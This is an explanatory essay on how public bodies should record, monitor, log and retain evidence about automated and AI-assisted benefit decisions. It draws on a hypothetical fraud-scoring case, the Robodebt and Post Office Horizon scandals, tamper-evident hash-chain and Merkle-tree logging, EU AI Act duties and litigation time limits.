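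Medical notes can become evidence in a veteran's claim for disability benefits. If an official refuses a claim because the notes do not mention a symptom, the veteran's lawyer has no way to find out whether a chat tool left it out. A field in each note naming any AI tool the clinician used would let the lawyer ask whether the tool omitted the symptom, and would let the department recheck a sample of notes written with AI tools. After the inspectors raised their concerns, the department planned to add an AI category to the error reports, which will help only when staff realise that AI contributed to an error.

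### What an acknowledged alert proves

The analyst opened the week 5 alert on the Monday of week 6. The caseworker refused the driver's claim eight days later.

That interval gives the driver's lawyer a new argument. In week 4 the office could reasonably rely on the test results in Approval A-17. By the Monday of week 6, it had evidence that either the software or the claims had changed, and a judge can ask whether it was rational to keep using the scores without finding out which. The lawyer can also argue that the procedure was unfair because the office never told the driver about the alert, so he could not use it to ask the office to disregard his score.

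The alert can justify an order to look at the driver's case again, but it does not prove that his own score was wrong. If refusals stayed at 24% for the next three weeks, caseworkers refused 1,080 of the 4,500 claims, 180 more than normal. The refusal rate cannot show whether his claim was one of the extra 180, so he still needs the decision log to show what went wrong in his case.

The office may reply that the analyst knew about the alert but the caseworker did not. That is a serious argument where the law asks what the decision-maker personally considered. It is less persuasive where the question is whether the office acted rationally, because the office arranged for alerts to go to someone who did not decide claims and had no power to stop the software.

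It is easier to show that an agency knew of a risk when the warning went to its leaders. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which set out the inspector general's preliminary findings on the chat tools, was a memorandum to the Under Secretary for Health, dated 7 January 2026, about a potential risk to patients. After that month, the department could hardly claim that its health leadership was unaware of the risk.

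A good monitoring record can also protect the office, provided it includes the analyst's reasons. Suppose the analyst had written on that Monday that a recheck of 50 refusals found one mistake, the usual number, and that the rise came from a warehouse closure. Continuing to use the software would then look reasonable, even if the analyst later turned out to be wrong. But an analyst may acknowledge forty alerts with a single click, which shows that the office received the warnings but gives it no defence for ignoring them. The software should therefore prompt the analyst to write a sentence on what they checked and what they decided.

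### Whether this discourages agencies from looking

If acknowledged alerts help claimants win, a cautious manager may prefer not to have any. For example, an office that never calculates its refusal rate by occupation will have no dated document showing that it knew about the drivers.

Some actions by American agencies are consistent with this worry. The reclassifications at the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, also removed the duty to monitor those systems. But weak monitoring can have more ordinary explanations. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told inspectors that they had put rapid access to the chat tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and one understood the official guidance as "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". ExecutiveGov likewise attributes the gaps in the IRS's data testing records to priorities, and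 neither account mentions a fear of being sued.

An agency can still lose in court because it failed to check its system, as South Wales Police did in *Bridges*. But that ruling rested on British equality law, and M-25-21 gives American claimants no equivalent basis for a claim. The worry is therefore more serious in the United States, where an agency faces less legal risk if it doesn't check.

Caputo proposes a presumption in favour of properly audited systems, which would reward agencies that monitor their systems. One evaluation can support thousands of decisions, so the cost of audits should grow more slowly than the caseload. Somebody outside the agency would have to set the standards for earning the presumption. Otherwise the benefits office could set its threshold at 35%, record eight weeks without an alert and ask the court to defer to it.

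Making monitoring compulsory is probably more reliable, because a missing record is then evidence of a breach. But this works only if the duty covers the relevant systems. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that follows this advice need not monitor such a tool under M-25-21, so a rejected applicant who suspects a pattern in the rejections may find that nobody has counted them.

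## Recording who intervened after something went wrong

The benefits office suspended version 3.2 at the end of week 8. If the only entry is "software suspended", the delivery driver's lawyer cannot tell who gave the order, why it took three weeks, or what the office planned to do for the people it had already refused.

### Kinds of intervention

The narrowest intervention corrects one case. If the caseworker learns that the driver's deposits were repayments for fuel, she can reverse her refusal without affecting anyone else's claim. This can leave a wider fault in place, because the driver, who had the best reason to complain, no longer has one. She should therefore record whether the same error could have affected other people and who checked.

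Changing a cut-off affects everyone the software scores afterwards. If an engineer raises the score at which a claim is marked high risk from 70 points to 80, that changes how many people face a closer check, so somebody with authority over the policy should approve it, even if it looks like routine tuning. The office should also record changes to the alert threshold. If an analyst had raised it from 23.1% to 25% in week 4, the 24% refusal rate in week 5 would not have triggered an alert.

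A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. The contractor kept the old label after changing the instructions in week 3, so an engineer told to "go back to 3.2" could reinstall the faulty instructions. The rollback entry needs the digests of both the removed version and its replacement, along with the approval that covers the replacement.

Suspension stops the software for everyone. The office must then decide whether caseworkers will handle claims by hand or leave them waiting, and a long wait for rent money may harm claimants more than the original fault. Restarting the software is legally closer to a new approval, because somebody is deciding to use a system that they know has failed before. Staff may not record the restart, however, because they think of it as a return to normal.

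### What the record should contain

A useful entry for the suspension might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Complaint from a drivers' union on the Thursday of week 8; alert at the end of week 5 |
| Options considered | Add a second human check; restore the original instructions; suspend |
| Person and authority | Director of benefits, by name, with the paragraph of the scheme of delegation |
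| Time | Friday of week 8, 16.30 |
| Cases affected | 9,000 claims scored since the start of week 3 |
| Condition for restart | A blind recheck shows no more errors than the launch test did, and the director signs a new approval |

The number of cases affected depends on when the fault began, which may be well before anyone noticed it. The software scored 4,500 claims after the alert. If the contractor's change at the start of week 3 caused the fault, the office has to review six weeks of claims, or 9,000. Assuming that weeks 3 and 4 were normal, about 2,040 of those claims were refused, and the office should contact the people who made them.

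The director should set the condition for restart when ordering the suspension. By week 10 there will be a backlog, and managers will be tempted to accept whatever test result they have.

A decision not to intervene needs the same entries. If the director had considered suspension in week 6 and rejected it, the reasons would matter as much to the driver as the reasons for suspending in week 8. In an emergency, an engineer who sees the software refusing everyone should stop it first and write the entry that afternoon, giving the time of the stop and the time of the entry.

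### Duties to stop and report

Under the EU's AI Act, an office that must suspend a risky system must also report the risk "without undue delay". After a "serious incident", Article 26 requires the office to inform the supplier immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the regulator.

The supplier must report the incident to the regulator in the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a limit of 15 days from when the supplier or, where applicable, the office becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement widespread enough to harm people in several member states. The supplier must report sooner if it establishes a probable link between the system and the harm before the deadline. It may send an incomplete report first.

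The time limit for reporting runs from awareness of the incident, so the date on which an analyst opened an alert may determine whether a report was late. The office should also log its attempts to reach the supplier. If it cannot reach the supplier, it must report the incident itself. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the Commission's draft guidance treats a supplier as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer.

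Wrongly refused benefits will not always count as a serious incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists serious harm to health, property or the environment, and infringements of fundamental rights, as serious incidents. A fault that singled out one nationality would very likely qualify, but one that misread every claimant's fuel receipts might not, even if some claimants lost their homes as a result.

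If a supplier has reason to think that its system breaks the Act, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell the bodies using it. But after a serious incident, the supplier must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A supplier should therefore save a copy of the faulty system before repairing it.

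artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty but, like the supplier's monitoring duty, it may have little effect until the classification rules apply.

M-25-21 sets no comparable timetable for American federal agencies. It requires an agency to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that does not follow the minimum practices, but the sentence imposing this duty names no official and sets no deadline. OMB also expects agencies to have a plan for stopping a system that performs badly, and to stop using the AI if they cannot adequately reduce the risk. Stopping a system does not oblige an agency to reopen decisions the system has already influenced. When the Department of Labor reported that it had paused or ended its non-compliant uses, a person whose request had been refused the month before would still have had to appeal individually.

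### Caputo's test for a material change

Repairing a system also changes how it treats people. OMB requires agencies to plan to reassess a system after a "significant modification", meaning one that makes earlier evaluations or documents misleading. Caputo goes further and proposes notice and an explanation after a material change. Full rulemaking for every adjustment would make updates impractical, but without any process an agency could silently change the rule it applies.

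Caputo suggests four tests of whether a change is material. The first is its effect on outcomes, such as the share of disability claims approved, and the agency would decide in advance how large a shift counts as material. The second is its effect on reasoning. If a model that relied on work history starts to rely on medical evidence, claimants need to send different documents, even if the approval rate stays the same. The third is whether the update makes the system worse for a particular group while improving it overall, and the fourth is whether the agency has replaced the basic design.

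An office can apply some of these tests by running old claims through both versions. Suppose the old and the repaired software each give high scores to 200 of the same 1,000 claims, but only 130 claims are on both lists. The share of high scores is unchanged, but 70 people have lost a high score and another 70 have gained one, so the repair would change how the office treats 14% of claimants. Caputo suggests that tools for examining a model's internal workings could help show whether its reasoning has shifted.

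Notice and an explanation are less than the usual American procedure for making rules, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments. One obstacle is *Perez v Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), in which the Supreme Court barred judges from requiring that procedure for changes to interpretive rules. Caputo replies that an update that changes the standard being applied has in practice amended the agency's rule, so the existing process for amendments should apply. But that process is normally the full procedure, and Caputo is asking for less. The argument also seems weaker for a fraud score that only selects files for closer review, since the agency may never have had a rule about that.

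Legislators who adopted the idea would need to let agencies make emergency repairs before explaining them to the public. Otherwise the benefits office might have to leave the faulty version running while it explained the repair.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt used automated arithmetic, rather than AI, to claim back welfare payments. The Department of Human Services (DHS) took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person could not disprove the difference, the department demanded money. As with the averaging rule in Michigan, someone who worked for half the year and honestly claimed benefits for the other half could seem to have been earning throughout.

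The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reconstructed who had known that this was unlawful. The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers advised the Department of Social Services (DSS) that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the commission found no evidence that the advice was passed on to DHS at that point.

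A cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The paper given to ministers did not mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers while the paper was being prepared.

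By the end of 2016, critics were publicly calling the scheme inaccurate, and some suggested it was unlawful. DHS paused it in January 2017 to fix problems recipients had encountered. That month Mark Gladman, a lawyer in the department, told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get outside advice. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reported that Gladman described the conversation in an email, which the royal commission displayed six years later.

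The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was also examining the scheme. The royal commission found that the Ombudsman received the 2014 advice, newer advice from 2017, and a false explanation that the earlier advice concerned a different proposal. The instructions given to the lawyer for the 2014 advice would have shown that the explanation was false, but officials deliberately withheld them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It concluded that four other people referred to it had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

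In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with the law, and DHS resumed it. DHS had made operational improvements but still used averaging, and the assurance that the scheme was legal rested on misleading information. The improvements and the independent review nevertheless made the restart look well founded on paper. A restart record that attached the 2014 advice and its instructions would have made the deception much harder.

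Another warning came in July 2017, when the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and the DHS general counsel sent a summary to the department's secretary, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In May 2018 DHS told DSS about a tribunal decision against averaging, and DSS asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. The Canberra Times reports that officials did not act on the firm's draft advice. Leaving unwelcome advice in draft lets a department treat the question as still open. The royal commission recommended that departments finalise such drafts within three months or document their reasons for not doing so.

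In 2019 the robodebt scheme faced challenges in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised in March that Madeleine Masterton's case "does not appear to be hopeless". The department dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling on averaging, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), but it kept the scheme running for everyone else.

Deanna Amato's case ended differently. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November DHS stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and the court declared, with the government's agreement, that Amato's debt was invalid. The government accepted that the information it had used could not show that she owed the money. Because the parties agreed, the judge did not have to resolve a legal dispute, and the order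 formally settled only her debt. But the government's concession was about the method, so other debts raised the same way were very hard to defend.

Renee Leon, who then ran DHS, told the royal commission that the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, had dismissed the Solicitor-General's advice. Robert denied this, as InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023) reported. A note of the meeting circulated to both of them at the time could have resolved the dispute.

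According to the Federal Court of Australia's class action judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement required it to pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs. The judge thought the scheme's failings should have been obvious to senior public servants.

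Proving what those officials knew required more documents. The government gave the royal commission more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and the commission heard 115 witnesses. It relied heavily on emails and briefs because direct evidence was "so lacking". It found that averaging did not follow the method that social security law required for calculating income, often produced wrong results and caused suffering. The new evidence also reopened the class action. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) dealt with an amended case that included misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that can depend on whether an official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, unlawfulness. The court set aside the original settlement and approved a new one.

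### Remote changes in the Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, around 1999. Horizon was conventional software, not AI. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office commonly held the subpostmaster running the branch responsible. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters and publicly denied that anyone could alter branch transactions remotely.

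About 550 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent, so the Post Office's denials had been untrue.

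Fujitsu's witnesses first said that transactions inserted in the original system could be identified because they would carry a counter number above 32. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, said that staff could also insert transactions through a branch's own counter, and the company's witnesses came to accept this during the case. A transaction inserted that way could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. This is the same defect as letting an AI agent use a caseworker's login, except that a subpostmaster wrongly named could face prosecution.

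The version introduced in 2010 had a dedicated tool for inserting a correcting transaction, and the Post Office argued that Fujitsu had used it only once. But some Fujitsu staff also had a powerful access role that let them change data by other means, and they used it more than 2,000 times. Until July 2015, the logs recorded when someone with this access signed on and off, but not what they did in between.

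The judgment did not establish that remote changes had caused each claimant's losses, and many uses of the access role may have been legitimate repairs. But for the years before July 2015, the log could not show whether someone had altered a particular branch's accounts. A subpostmaster who suspected a remote change had no record to support the claim, and for years also faced a legal presumption that computers work properly.

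In Robodebt, officials put warnings in writing, but the scheme continued. An inquiry with powers to compel evidence could later date each warning, identify who had received it and ask them why they had continued. This took years, and an ordinary claimant could not have done it alone, but the written warnings made it possible. Because entries were missing from Horizon's records, even a full trial could establish only what Fujitsu's staff had been able to do, not everything they had done.

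The delivery driver could face either problem. If the director had written in week 6 that suspending the software would create too large a backlog, the driver's lawyer could argue that this was a bad reason to keep using suspect scores. But if the contractor had quietly switched between the old and new instructions during week 7 and logged only its sign-in times, nobody could establish which instructions had produced the driver's score, and his lawyer would have no named person's decision to challenge.

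## Keeping records complete, unaltered and available long enough

The driver's lawyer may not see the log for case 20718 until months after the refusal, and the office the driver is suing keeps it until then. The lawyer therefore needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed it. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect that someone has altered or deleted an entry, although it cannot prevent them from doing so.

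### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns any text into a short code, the same kind of digest that can identify a software version. In a hash chain, the software calculates each new digest from the new entry and the digest before it. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed system for controlling and logging what AI agents do, uses this rule:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous digest, ∥ means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function.

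A toy version that can be checked by hand starts from 0. For each entry, it multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the driver's log has three entries: a score of 82, six minutes with the bank statements open, and the code 1 for a refusal. A manager later changes the six minutes to ten, to make the check look more careful.

| Entry | Original value | Original digest | Value after the change | Digest after the change |
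|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 2. Minutes with statements open | 6 | 80 | 10 | 84 |
| 3. Decision | 1 | 61 | 1 | 89 |

The last digest changes from 61 to 89 although nobody edited the third entry. Deleting the second entry would have changed it to 75. Anyone who wrote down 61 on the day of the refusal can repeat the calculation and see that the log has changed.

The toy rule has only 100 possible digests, so the manager could easily invent a different log that also ends in 61. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, each 32 bytes long, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

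### Why an outsider must hold a checkpoint

A manager who controls the whole log can change the six to a ten and then recalculate every later digest. The altered chain is consistent, so only someone who still has the number 61 can tell that it is false. The office therefore needs to send its latest digest, called a checkpoint, to somebody it does not control, such as an external auditor. It can do this daily without revealing anything useful about claimants.

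Cloud companies offer similar checks, but the customer usually has to trust the company that runs the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) criticizes Amazon's CloudTrail service for this, and points out that such trust fails when the log's operator is a party to the dispute. In judicial review, the operator is often the defendant or its contractor.

A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If the office sends one at midnight, the manager has nearly fourteen hours to rewrite a refusal entered at 10.25. Hourly checkpoints would cut this to less than an hour.

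Designers disagree about who should hold the checkpoint. *Mandato* would use an outside timestamping service, and notes that EU law presumes a checkpoint is intact if a service with the right official status sealed it. *Agent Flight Recorder* anchors its log to a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, to avoid relying on one authority. But *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) warns that blockchain logging needs a network of machines and adds delay. A benefits office probably does not need a blockchain, because the office and the driver can both rely on an auditor with no stake in the case.

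### Merkle trees and short proofs

To check one entry in a hash chain against today's checkpoint, the lawyer would have to recalculate every later digest, which would require the entries of thousands of other claimants. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs.

The software first calculates a digest for each of the driver's three entries. It joins the digests of entries 1 and 2 and hashes the result, then joins that to the digest of entry 3 and hashes again. The final digest, called the root, goes to the auditor as the checkpoint. The office can then prove to the lawyer that the six-minute entry belongs to the log without showing him the other two entries, by giving him that entry and the digests of the others. He hashes the entry, combines the result with the first digest and then the third, hashing after each step, and checks that the final digest matches the auditor's root.

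Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold, so twenty levels can hold 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A proof for a log of about a million entries therefore needs 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Real designs can need more. *Right to History* (2026) cites one that needed 3 KB for 80 million events, though most refusal letters would still be larger than that as computer files.

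Crosby and Wallach introduced that design in 2009 in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They assumed that the log's keeper might be dishonest, and required the keeper to prove both that an entry is still there and that today's log agrees with earlier versions. Their "history tree" accepts new entries only at the end. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains that a short proof can therefore show that one version extends another. An auditor holding the roots from weeks 6 and 8 could confirm, without reading the log, that nobody had removed the week 5 alert in between. The method should be fast enough for an office that scores 1,500 claims a week, since Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 new entries a second.

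These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft internet standard for website security, describes public logs of the certificates that verify websites' identities. The log issues a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen it can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log cannot supply the proof, that is evidence that it has not operated correctly. The benefits office could print a similar signed timestamp on each refusal letter. The driver would then have his own evidence that an entry for case 20718 existed on that Tuesday.

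### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the caseworker typed that she had read the employer's letter when she had not, the chain proves only that she typed it. A chain would also have preserved the contractor's wrong version label and the gaps in Horizon's access logs.

Completeness needs separate checks. The simplest is to number the entries, so that a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 shows that an entry is missing. But logging software assigns a number only when it writes an entry, so an event it never logged leaves no gap in the sequence.

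To find events missing from the log, the office has to compare it with another system's output. Suppose the office posts 1,500 decision letters in week 7, but the log contains only 1,488 decisions. Matching the case numbers identifies the 12 that are missing. If staff do this every week, the caseworkers may still remember what happened, and a fault in the logging software will not go unnoticed for a year. Staff should also look for logged refusals with no matching letter, because those claimants may not know about the decision.

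Some uses of software produce no letter, such as when a score only moves a claim to the back of the queue. If a supplier charges for each use, its invoice provides another count to check against the log. A bill for 1,700 scores when the log shows 1,500 needs an explanation, although the software may only have retried some of them.

The hardest events to log are those that should have happened but did not. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard (prEN 18229-1), includes them in its definition of an event. If the benefits office had set a two-day limit for a decision on the week 5 alert, its software could have logged "no decision recorded" on the Wednesday of week 6. The driver's lawyer would then have had a dated record of the omission, and somebody might have acted sooner.

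Entries can also disappear by accident. Software may confirm that a caseworker's decision is saved while the entry is still in temporary memory, where a power cut would erase it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) measures whether software can recover a decision that it has confirmed as saved. A log can also run out of space. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 would have a system's technical documentation specify how the system handles such a failure. It is safer for a benefits office to stop scoring until the log works again, because otherwise it will refuse people based on scores that it cannot later produce.

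### Rerunning a decision made with a language model

One way to test a log is to run the software again on the same input. Suppose the benefits office had used a language model to summarise the driver's evidence, and the summary left out the employer's letter about fuel. His lawyer may want to know whether the model would leave the letter out again.

The office would need the exact model version and the whole prompt, including any standing instructions that the supplier or contractor added. If the model searched a collection of policy notes, the office would need to have kept the passages it retrieved, as they were worded that day. The office would also need to have kept the settings, particularly the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

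Even with all of this, the second summary may differ from the first. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and it normally picks among the likely ones at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes it always pick the most probable one, but rounding can still change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A model does billions of such sums, and their order can depend on the hardware and on the other requests the supplier's machines are handling. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

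A rerun that differs therefore does not prove that the log is false. Many reruns are more informative than one. If 30 out of 100 omit the letter, the model has a recurring weakness that has probably affected other claimants. If none do, the original omission may have been a rare accident, or the office may not have stored everything that went into the prompt. The driver's own challenge depends on what the caseworker read, so keeping the original summary matters more than being able to reproduce it.

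Rerunning may also become impossible, because many public bodies use models that run on a supplier's computers, and suppliers retire old models. Once a model is retired, even a perfect record of its inputs can't be used for a rerun, and a newer model's summary is weak evidence of what the old one would have written. The office could negotiate continued access for as long as claimants can sue, though a supplier may refuse or charge heavily for it. It could instead choose a model it can download and keep, along with the software needed to run it. If neither is possible, it should run a large sample of past cases before the retirement date and store the results.

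### The two logging standards

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers event logging in all kinds of AI systems. A log entry can include the time, the source, the type of event (such as a user overriding the system) and the data itself. Entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible. The supplier would have to explain how it chooses which events to log and justify the accuracy of any timestamps. A claimant's lawyer could use that justification when a refusal and its reasons have the same timestamp. Under the draft, logging "can include" checks for tampering, but that passage does not require a hash chain.

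prEN 18229-1 is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. For the Act's purposes, the European draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the automatic logs for a regulator or supplier to verify two things: that the system worked like the version on the market, and that it stayed within its intended purpose.

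This is much narrower than what a reviewing court needs. The benefits office's software could work exactly as sold even though the caseworker had no authority to refuse the claim. A public body that buys a compliant system will still have to record legal powers, named officials and reasons itself.

Neither standard was final in June 2026, when Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had become a final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the European standard, about six months before the logging duties begin for benefits systems. Suppliers who follow it would be legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act, but only after the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the first standard to reach that stage concerns quality management.

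### Six months of logs and six years to sue

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, but it does not require anyone to keep the logs that long. A body that uses such a system must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the Commission's text of Article 26. Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for suppliers. Each duty covers only logs under that party's control, so if a contractor hosts the system, the contract should specify who keeps which logs.

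People often have longer than six months to sue.

| Type of claim | Usual time limit |
|---|---|
| Judicial review in England and Wales | Promptly, and within three months |
| Claim under the UK's Human Rights Act | One year |
| Most claims for damages for civil wrongs in England and Wales, including misfeasance in public office | Six years |
| Court challenge to a final refusal of US Social Security benefits | 60 days from notice of the decision |
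| Most challenges to US federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act | Six years |

Keeping logs for six months looks sufficient for an English judicial review only if the case moves quickly. A claimant who files in the last week of the third month may still be waiting for the office's evidence three months later. An office that deletes logs automatically at that point could lose the log during the case unless someone switches the deletion off.

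The American six-year limit is twelve times the European minimum. In *Corner Post* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the six years start when the agency's action injures the person suing. Someone first harmed by a rule in 2031 may therefore have until 2037 to challenge it, even if the agency adopted it in 2024. An agency that relied on test results or an approval file to justify such a rule would need them for that whole time.

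Systemic errors can take years to surface. Michigan's 93% error rate became public 38 months after the automated fraud findings began. If the state had deleted each log after six months, the earliest logs would have been gone for more than two and a half years by then. Courts made their main findings on Horizon roughly twenty years after the Post Office began to introduce it.

Different records therefore need different retention periods. Approval files, change logs and checkpoints contain little about claimants, so an office could reasonably keep them for the life of the system plus the longest time limit for suing. It should normally keep decision logs for as long as the person affected can bring a claim. Weekly totals, such as the number of refusals, can usually be kept indefinitely. Six months may be enough for server timings and other technical detail, provided an alert or complaint stops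 the deletion.

prEN 18229-1 takes a different approach where a system could cause irreversible harm. Suppliers would have to provide for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This fits the Michigan case better than a fixed number of months. But the supplier assesses whether the harm is irreversible, and could miss the consequences of a wrong refusal. The office can repay the driver's benefit, but if he lost his home in the meantime, a payment may not get it back. Nobody can know in advance, either, how long a fault will stay hidden.

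### Deleting personal data without losing the evidence

A log detailed enough to show what the caseworker read may contain the driver's bank details and a minute-by-minute account of her working day. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), like its UK counterpart, does not allow bodies to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The amended AI Act, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, leaves the GDPR in force, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs gives way where data protection law provides otherwise. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, treats six months as a baseline for retention schedules.

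Keeping a decision log for six years can still be lawful. The GDPR's right to have data erased does not apply where someone needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. But the office has to connect each kind of data to a claim someone could realistically make. It would struggle to justify keeping every claimant's bank statements just because they might be useful one day. Similarly, VDE's summary of ISO/IEC 24970 says that only logs required by law or a regulator should go into long-term storage, with rules on who may read, change or delete them.

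Deleting records too readily can also destroy the data needed to test for bias, as it did in *Bridges*. An office can reduce the conflict between privacy and bias testing by removing names and account numbers from old decision logs while keeping the score, version, outcome and broad occupation. Analysts could still check years later whether the software had treated delivery drivers differently, although in a small office the remaining details might identify someone.

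Removing an entry from a hash chain changes every later digest, so *Mandato* puts only a digest of each sensitive value in the log and stores the value elsewhere. The office can later delete the value without breaking the chain. Each value must be hashed together with a long random number, or someone could recover simple facts by guessing. For example, a century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second.

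The office cannot recover a deleted value from its digest. But it could send the driver a copy of his log, including the random numbers, with the refusal letter. He could then prove years later that his copy matches the auditor's checkpoint, even if the office had erased its own copy. This would work only for claimants who kept the letter, so it would not justify deleting everything early.

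## How the records come before a court

The delivery driver's lawyer starts with little more than a refusal letter. The benefits office, which is the defendant, holds the decision log, the approval record, the week 5 alert and its emails with the contractor. How much of this a judge sees depends on the country and on what the lawyer can persuade a court to order.

### Why one person's file may not be enough

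The driver's own file could prove that the caseworker ignored his employer's letter, but proving that the software treats delivery drivers unfairly would take evidence of what happened to other people. Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens explain in *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State* why challenges to digital systems tend to need this wider evidence. In *Detention Action* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a judge assessing whether a system is fair must look at "the full run of cases". The claimant has to show that the unfairness is inherent in the system, and a few bad decisions are not enough to prove that.

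If the lawyer finds six delivery drivers whom the office wrongly refused, those refusals could be isolated mistakes affecting 1% of the roughly 600 drivers it scored in the eight weeks. If the six came from a random sample of 60, they would suggest about 60 wrong refusals in all. Only the office can draw such a sample, because only it has a list of everyone it scored.

Tomlinson and colleagues, like Sales, expect claimants to rely more on design documents, such as data-sharing agreements between departments and officials' research with users. These documents are usually easier to get, but they record how officials intended a system to work, and the system may be unlawful because it works differently in practice.

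Claimants may therefore try to test a system from outside. Researchers who study websites send them repeated queries and record the answers, or create accounts for invented users. A lawyer would struggle to test a benefits office this way, because submitting an invented claim may be fraud. A judge might instead ask the office to run pairs of test claims that differ only in the claimant's occupation. English courts have accepted invented examples before. In *UNISON* (2017), a challenge to employment tribunal fees, they allowed well-constructed examples of hypothetical people to help prove that typical claimants could not afford the fees.

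### The British duty of candour

In judicial review, English courts rely on a public body's duty of candour instead of a general exchange of documents. The duty covers the facts, and also the body's reasoning if the documents it has disclosed do not make that clear. It lasts until the case ends. But the body's own lawyers decide what is relevant, and they may not know which technical records exist.

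The evidence is usually what the decision-maker had at the time, plus anything that bears on whether the procedure was proper. The caseworker never saw the week 5 alert, so the office might leave it out. The driver's lawyer can make that much harder by also challenging the office's decision to keep using the software after the alert, because the office cannot candidly explain that decision without mentioning the alert.

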